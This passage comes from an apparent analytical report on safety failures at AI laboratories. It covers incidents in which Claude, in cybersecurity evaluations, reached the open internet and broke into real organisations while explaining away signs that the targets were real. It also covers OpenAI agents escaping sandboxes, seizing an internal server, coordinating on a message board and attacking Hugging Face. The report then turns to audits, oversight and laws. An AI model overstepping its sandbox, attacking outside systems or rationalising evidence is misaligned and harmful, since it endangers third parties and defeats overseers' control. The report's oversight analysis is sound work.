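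Neither company knew the connection was open. Anthropic does not say which was supposed to check, and each may have assumed the other had. This is a simple case of fragmented command. The instructions to the model recorded what people believed about the environment, much as the standing orders on the Herald of Free Enterprise let the captain assume the doors were shut.

The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, but Anthropic did not find any of them until July. It had concentrated its monitoring on training and on its staff's use of AI agents, and it concedes that this work missed evaluations, especially outside ones. It watched some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

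Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found the three incidents in six of them. Reading a random 1 per cent of the transcripts would have given staff about a 6 per cent chance of finding at least one of the six, and reading 10 per cent would have given them about a 47 per cent chance. Testing the connection before the exercise began would have revealed the fault whatever Claude did. Anthropic now asks its partners to run this test before every evaluation and to confirm that each task can be solved.

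Anthropic acted quickly once it started looking. It began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure. That day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all cybersecurity evaluations before confirming any incident. It identified the three incidents on 24 July and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

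Anthropic's staff therefore stopped work because they suspected a problem, which OpenAI's staff had not done in June. The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic's staff had just read about Hugging Face and knew what such signs could mean. Anthropic later paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still paused pending manual review at the end of August.

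#### A fourth incident

In August, while gathering records for a METR review that had not yet begun, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it had said that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, partly because Claude had written that it believed the targets were simulated. After a longer analysis, Anthropic concluded that Claude had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on what the model wrote. It blamed this reliance on its wish to publish quickly. Other companies writing their first account of an incident will face the same conflict between speed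 and accuracy.

METR's agreement to investigate the four incidents is broader than the terms it had at OpenAI. It runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators.

METR does not appear to have published the results of its investigation into the hacking incidents by early November, so for now almost everything known about who did what comes from Anthropic. Two other METR reports on Anthropic are easily confused with this investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. The other, dated 5 November, covers AI in Anthropic's research and is separate from the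 investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### Internal tools at OpenAI

Researchers at OpenAI often modified the tools they used for testing, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report of November 2026. Three people familiar with the company's practices said nobody consistently tested these changes for security problems. They also said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes where researchers test new models in isolation.

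OpenAI told Reuters that it has a strong approach to security and now regularly reviews its internal tools. This statement does not specify when the reviews began, and it does not clearly contradict the three sources. But the sources are anonymous, and their main worry was that outsiders might break in. The Reuters report does not link any particular untested change to the agents' escape in July.

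They describe a familiar kind of workaround, in which a researcher adjusts a sandbox so that an experiment will run and nobody notices that the change has also weakened a barrier. OpenAI similarly says in its own report that security gaps often come from several unrelated changes or from people who lack the background to see the effect of a change.

Reuters also spoke to five people who said staff had raised wider security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board, starting before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Some came to think management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, argued publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". These are views about motive and do not show that competition caused any particular lapse.

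One source said that in August a senior executive reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security. Anthropic says it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in a programme that began in April, and that its product teams paused most new features. Both companies could evidently find the staff for security when leaders made it the priority. Anthropic began moving engineers before its incidents came to light, but it still overlooked outside evaluations in the programme.

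### Which rules did the dismissed researchers break?

The three safety staff whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October disagree with the company about what the rules were. OpenAI first said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", which they deny. According to Financial Express, they wrote in their letter that internal policies were still developing during the Hugging Face investigation.

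Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR during that investigation. Forlini reports his claim that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it had dismissed him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. The letter says Korbak believed he was following OpenAI's policies and norms. It also says Mikita Balesni checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material with outsiders.

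Jasmine Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for getting into an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but nobody did. She says she later opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive at once. If her account is right, she still had access after the reason for it had ended, and the only safeguard left was her care in using it.

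OpenAI says its investigation found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter describes. It also says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and it did not link the dismissals to Hugging Face or to communication with METR.

Both accounts could be partly true if OpenAI had a clear general rule about confidential information but no specific rule about what its METR contact could say. Staff in that position rely on custom and their managers' approval until somebody more senior applies the general rule. OpenAI could resolve much of the dispute by publishing the policy as it stood in August, including the parts that covered outside investigators.

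### Authority, barriers, novelty and hindsight

Unclear authority explains only some of these events. OpenAI's responders took a server offline on 5 July and began stopping the runs on 19 July, apparently without a long argument over who was allowed to. They seem to have had the power to act once they thought the situation was serious. On 27 June they did not think it was, and a clearer line of command would have helped only if it had brought in someone who knew about the earlier observation. At Anthropic, it was unclear who was responsible for checking the connection, but the company had no trouble stopping the tests.

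The argument for technical barriers is stronger in Anthropic's case. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, which is hard to dispute. But somebody has to confirm that a barrier is in place, so a check was missing too.

The explanation is weaker for OpenAI, which repaired its barriers on 5 and 6 July and restarted the tests the next day. The agents then found a previously unknown flaw. Better isolation would have made this harder, and several independent layers might have prevented it. But if engineers fix only the latest weakness, agents that keep looking will find another. Before restarting, OpenAI needed to consider the agents' behaviour as well as the state of the server.

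The novelty of the behaviour is a partial excuse. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation, and one of the outside investigators titled a piece *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. If specialists who study such risks were surprised, on-call engineers in June could hardly have been expected to foresee hundreds of agents cooperating in a break-in. But they didn't need to foresee it to escalate what was already visible. A team had seen agents crossing a boundary in May, and the responders saw them using the message board in June. The novelty was itself a reason to escalate, since no existing rule established that the behaviour was safe. The excuse also doesn't cover the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests, which was not new.

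Hindsight is harder to rule out. OpenAI says that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Its monitoring tools may have raised hundreds of similar alerts that year, nearly all harmless, and nobody outside the company knows how many. According to a New York Times report in The Straits Times, two employees had warned executives about inadequate security months before the attack. This suggests that some people saw the general danger in advance, but not that the alert of 27 June stood out from the others.

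OpenAI could use its own records to test whether the 27 June alert stood out only in hindsight. It could give outside security engineers the file from that day and 50 other alerts from the same months, with the dates and outcomes removed, and ask which runs they would have stopped. If they picked the June alert no more often than the others, the on-call staff made an ordinary decision that turned out badly. If most of the engineers picked it, it would be hard to argue that the warning was clear only in hindsight.

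The restart on 7 July is harder to excuse on these grounds. By then staff knew that agents had taken control of an internal server, which was a clear alert, and the reports from May and June already existed. Someone only had to ask colleagues whether they had seen anything like it before turning the tests back on.

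## How far AI laboratories resemble other high-hazard organisations

The disregarded warnings at OpenAI and the unchecked connection in Anthropic's tests closely resemble failures on Piper Alpha and the Herald of Free Enterprise. Barkett et al. (2026) and Kroll et al. (2026) argue that AI developers are prone to the same organisational failures as older industries. If they are right, laboratories could borrow remedies that other industries took decades to develop. But an AI laboratory differs from a chemical plant in ways that affect which remedies would work.

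### The argument for likeness

Barkett and colleagues find four mechanisms behind the Challenger, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX disasters, and argue that all four now operate together in AI development.

The first claimed similarity is pressure to produce. According to this claim, people who argue for caution at AI companies now have to prove their case, as the engineers did before the Challenger launch. Three of the four works cited for this date from 2014 to 2018, so they can offer predictions of a race but no observations of how today's laboratories make decisions. OpenAI's executives reportedly said that tests had to move quickly so models could come out on time, which is more direct evidence of this pressure.

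Another mechanism is false assurance from past success. When a model passes its benchmarks and causes no visible harm after release, it becomes harder to argue for stricter tests of the next, more capable model. Barkett and colleagues point out that models have often passed evaluations while behaving in worrying ways that the evaluations did not cover.

They also describe "structural secrecy", in which the ordinary division of labour keeps warnings from reaching decision-makers. Their main evidence is that safety researchers have publicly left, but researchers who feel that managers listen to them have less reason to leave, so those who left are not typical. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack is better evidence, because one team knew about the agents' message board while the leaders responsible for incidents did not.

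The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. AI developers write, apply and enforce most of their own safety rules, much as Boeing's employees did certification work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). But AI companies never had a regulator as strong as the FAA, so there was less oversight to erode.

All three historical cases are disasters because organisations seldom open their records so fully unless one has happened. But most companies have deadlines, divide up their work and take comfort from past success, and most never cause a disaster.

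Barkett and colleagues accept that their evidence is consistent with drift but does not prove it. Staff departures and repeated policy changes could also mean that companies are learning under difficult conditions. Barkett and colleagues also concede that an O-ring is easier to inspect than an AI model, and that AI companies are much more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage.

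Kroll and colleagues draw on a wider range of accidents and describe six recurring failings: organisations underestimate risk, reward growth more than safety, work in a permanent rush, suppress bad news, assume that a system is safe if its parts are, and leave operators or users to take the blame.

Some AI failures are well documented. One American healthcare model used the cost of patients' care to estimate how ill they were. Black patients had lower costs for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had worried about bias. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking her bicycle across the road. Its software had failed to recognise her, and prosecutors charged the safety driver.

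These examples are good evidence that AI products can fail in familiar ways, but they do not come from the laboratories that build the most capable models. Kroll and colleagues mostly assert that those laboratories have the same failings, such as safety reviewers who lack a veto. That is true of OpenAI's advisory group, but at Google DeepMind a governance body must find the safety case adequate before a release.

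They also overstate one precedent. They write that investigators found no departure from procedure at Chernobyl, but the Soviet regulator's commission found four departures, including the withdrawal of too many control rods.

Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about remedies. Researchers have proposed many standard documents for describing models and datasets, but have rarely checked whether these improve safety.

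### Five differences

#### Little operating experience

The five steps for inserting a catheter came from long experience of infections. AI laboratories have no such experience, and Barkett and colleagues note that current industry practice becomes the standard for lack of anything better. The case for detailed instructions on how to train or test a new kind of model is therefore weaker, because the person writing them may know no more than the engineer. This lack of experience also makes rules about recording and sharing surprises more important, since that is how an industry gains experience.

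#### Research that nobody can script

Researchers cannot write out every step of an experiment in advance when each step depends on the last result. This weakens the case for procedures that govern the experiment itself, but hardly affects the case for deciding beforehand how to isolate the test, who must be told about anything unexpected and who may approve a restart. The Chernobyl test was also an experiment, and its programme set a minimum reactor power.

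#### Software that changes daily

A developer may change a model's instructions, tools or filters several times in a week. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate assessment can become misleading within days. Long descriptions of an AI system are therefore less useful than long descriptions of an aircraft.

Software makes some rules easier to enforce. Kroll and colleagues quote advice from 1915 that machines should make it "mechanically necessary" for an operator to take a safety step before going on. A laboratory's software could similarly prevent a hacking test from starting until it had confirmed that the test had no internet connection. Nobody would have to remember the check, though the laboratory would need a rule about who may switch it off.

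#### Disputed hazards

People agree less about the dangers of AI than about the danger of a reactor meltdown. Kroll and colleagues reject the framing of AI as an existential risk, which they think distracts from harms that are already happening. Barkett and colleagues warn that a large enough AI failure might leave no chance to recover and learn from it.

This disagreement weakens the case for expensive procedures but not for cheap ones, such as testing a connection. Suppose a check halves the chance of an accident that would cost $10 billion. If the check costs $1 million, it is worth having when the chance of the accident without it is above 1 in 5,000. Someone who puts that chance at 1 in 100 will want the check, and someone who puts it at 1 in 100,000 will not. If the check costs only $10,000, the break-even point is 1 in 500,000, and both should want it.

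#### Logs that record what people forget

AI laboratories automatically log what their models do, and their programming tools record every change to the code, whereas a control room in 1988 kept few records of what people did. The logs and code histories weaken the argument that staff must write things down because they will forget them.

A log is useful only if somebody reads it. Anthropic had transcripts of its incidents for months before anyone found them. Kroll and colleagues write that software tools track changes to the code, while developers record the decisions behind those changes in ad hoc notes at best. OpenAI could reconstruct when its agents took over a server, but it has not said who approved the restart. Automatic logs reduce the need for forms about what the machine did, but not the need for a written record of who made each decision and why.

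### Copying high-reliability organisations

Some people who expect AI to become very dangerous have proposed that laboratories adopt the habits of high-reliability organisations, as many hospitals have tried to do. Staff would treat near misses as warnings, whoever understood a problem best would make the decisions about it, and everyone with influence would be ready to stop work. Supporters want laboratories to start early because these habits take years to form. They also want a plan for what staff will do during a pause, since managers find it hard to stop a project if doing so would leave staff idle and worried about their jobs.

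Critics reply that carriers and hospitals repeat similar work and soon discover their mistakes, while AI researchers often do neither. Checklists that do not fit the work may teach people to tick the boxes without following the steps, which would produce the normalisation of deviance that the proposal is meant to prevent. Deferring to expertise is also harder when the best model builders are not necessarily the best judges of danger.

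AI laboratories may resemble companies that design computer chips or self-driving cars more closely than they resemble aircraft carriers. These companies build something new in stages, and many have a large separate team that looks for faults before release. But chip designers can specify what a correct chip should do far more fully than anyone can specify the behaviour of a general-purpose AI model.

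Kroll and colleagues favour several high-reliability practices but warn that a company cannot install a culture like an operating system. They think permission to raise a concern achieves little unless managers have agreed beforehand to treat certain concerns as decisive. They also cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had limited effect when colleagues saw the dissent as an exercise.

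The best example of a prior agreement for AI laboratories comes from the software industry. Under site reliability engineering, a method described by engineers at Google, a team sets an "error budget", which limits how much a service may fail. A service that promises to be available 99.9 per cent of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once those minutes are used up, the team delays new features. Managers can usually overrule the delay, but they have to account for their decision in a review.

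An error budget works because failures happen often enough to count, and because they cost the company money immediately. A budget for catastrophes would look untouched until the first one happened. A laboratory would have to count something more frequent, such as cases where an agent crossed a boundary and staff had not yet explained why.

### What auditors would need to see

Outsiders can read a laboratory's safety framework, but they cannot easily find out whether staff follow it. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, with increasing access:

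| Level of assurance | Typical access | Can auditors see a gap between rule and practice? |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | The model, some internal documents and a few interviews, usually over several weeks | No |
| Moderate | Decision records, escalation logs and interviews across departments, over months | Yes, in the areas they examine |
| High | Any system or decision, and relevant internal messages, over several years | Yes, including most attempts to hide it |
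| Very high | Continuous checks, tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Yes, even if the company is trying to deceive them |

They estimate, very roughly, that a limited audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a moderate one $1 million or more. In January 2026 they thought moderate audits could begin that year, but the two higher levels were not yet feasible. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, so they have an interest in seeing more audits. But they also criticise the field's current practice. As of December 2025, outside assessors mostly tested models and paid little attention to safety culture or to how companies managed risk.

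Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company, because an audit of one well-run product can miss a riskier system elsewhere. Even an accurate audit of OpenAI's public models could have missed the unreleased prototype involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

An auditor with access to escalation logs might have found the advice of 27 June to let the test continue. But the team that saw the message board in May may never have filed a report, in which case the auditor could have learned what the team saw only through an interview.

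### Legal duties in December 2026

Three American states and the European Union have made some of these checks compulsory, or soon will. The state laws cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and put most of the duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each law applies to any such developer whose models are available in that state, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

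| Law or code | Position in December 2026 | Time allowed to report an incident | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State receives regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| EU Code of Practice | In use by signatories since August 2025, with enforcement due from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside evaluators test new models, with some exceptions |
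| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | No compulsory audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, with most duties starting in 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | Annual independent audit from 2028 |

Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, explain that SB 53 makes a large developer's published framework legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. This gives companies a reason to follow their own rules, but also to write looser ones, because it is much harder to show that a developer broke a promise to use "holistic judgment" than a promise to stop at a particular test score.

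#### Incident reports

Reporting laws work best for harm that has already happened. California's SB 53 defines critical incidents to include certain deaths and injuries, and cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so whether the law covered it may depend on how one classifies the agents' behaviour. The sighting of the message board in May was probably the most useful early warning, but it would be even less likely to qualify.

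Under the EU Code, a company must explain more, giving the European AI Office a root cause analysis and a description of the chain of events, with a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Such a report could show who approved a restart, though the public might never see it. Barkett and colleagues recommend also collecting reports of near misses through an anonymous, no-fault system like American aviation's.

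#### Protection for staff

SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for warnings. The law protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their supervisors or colleagues with the power to act. Kodama and Chen's summary does not include private groups such as METR among these recipients, so the law might offer little help to an employee in a dispute like the one at OpenAI over what staff may tell outside researchers.

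#### Compulsory audits

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of AI developers' safety practices, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. The auditors will check whether a company follows its safety framework. They will send full reports to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, and the public will get redacted summaries, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

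TechNet, an industry group, objected to Illinois's AI accountability bill on the grounds that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that specialist firms and large accounting companies could already do the work (Schweikert 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and lawmakers delayed its start from 2027 to 2028.

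Didech may be right that enough firms exist, but TechNet has a point about standards. An auditor who checks only that each required document exists could approve a framework that staff ignore, just as QinetiQ approved the Nimrod's safety case without reading the reports. Illinois's auditors will need at least the records and interviews used in a moderate-assurance audit to find where practice differs from the written rules.

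Congress could still change this. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would have stopped states from imposing new audit and incident-reporting duties. In November one of its sponsors released an outline that would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In early December there was still no comprehensive federal law, as Keith (2026) notes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

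### Watching ordinary work

Observers have sat in cockpits on thousands of normal flights, and Iszatt-White rode in the vans with British road crews. The evidence about AI laboratories, by contrast, comes from the companies, from short investigations by invitation, and from employees who spoke publicly or to reporters. None of it is a systematic record of daily work inside a frontier laboratory, meaning one that builds the most capable models.

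Kroll and colleagues cite several studies of AI practitioners, published between 2019 and 2023. The practitioners struggled to use internal tools for safety and ethics, and reported that their organisations' structures and incentives got in the way. These studies are useful evidence about the wider industry, but they cannot show how often staff at OpenAI or Anthropic follow a particular rule.

#### A test using public documents

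Barkett and colleagues suggest studying how companies revise their safety frameworks. Revisions should follow new information about safety if a company is learning, but should follow competitors' moves and become more permissive if it is drifting.

Timing alone would be weak evidence that a company revised its rules because of a rival's release. If rivals released important models every three weeks on average, at irregular intervals, a revision on a randomly chosen day would still have about a 76 per cent chance of coming within 30 days of a release. It would be better for researchers to ask reviewers who don't know the date or the company whether each change loosens or tightens the rules, and whether the stated reason involves new evidence about the hazard. The study would still cover only what companies write.

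#### A study inside the laboratories

Researchers could learn what staff do in practice by placing observers in several laboratories for at least six months. Managers would have to promise, as airlines do, not to punish anyone for what the observers saw. The observers would randomly choose training runs and evaluations that had not yet begun, and list the written requirements for each. They would then compare the list with the logs, watch handovers and decisions, and ask staff the reasons for any departures from the rules.

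Other researchers, who did not know which runs had departed from the rules, would count near misses, such as an agent crossing a boundary or an alert that never reached anyone with the authority to act. If near misses occurred on 5 per cent of runs that followed the rules and 10 per cent of runs that did not, about 430 runs of each kind would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The study would need more runs if the same teams carried out many of them.

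Risky experiments might cause both departures from procedure and near misses, so the researchers would have to grade each run's difficulty before it started. They could get stronger evidence by randomly choosing which teams first adopt a new rule, such as requiring a named person to approve every restart.

The observers could also plant harmless alerts that the written rules require staff to escalate. Some software companies similarly cause small failures on purpose to see how well their systems recover. If staff escalated 45 of 60 planted alerts, the true escalation rate would probably lie between 64 and 86 per cent. The alerts would have to be rare, or staff might treat real ones as drills.

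Companies would worry about trade secrets and about how a regulator or court might use the results. The problem of trade secrets can be solved, since Anthropic has agreed to let its employees share confidential information with METR's investigators. But Anthropic agreed to this after four incidents, and this study would have to begin without waiting for an incident.
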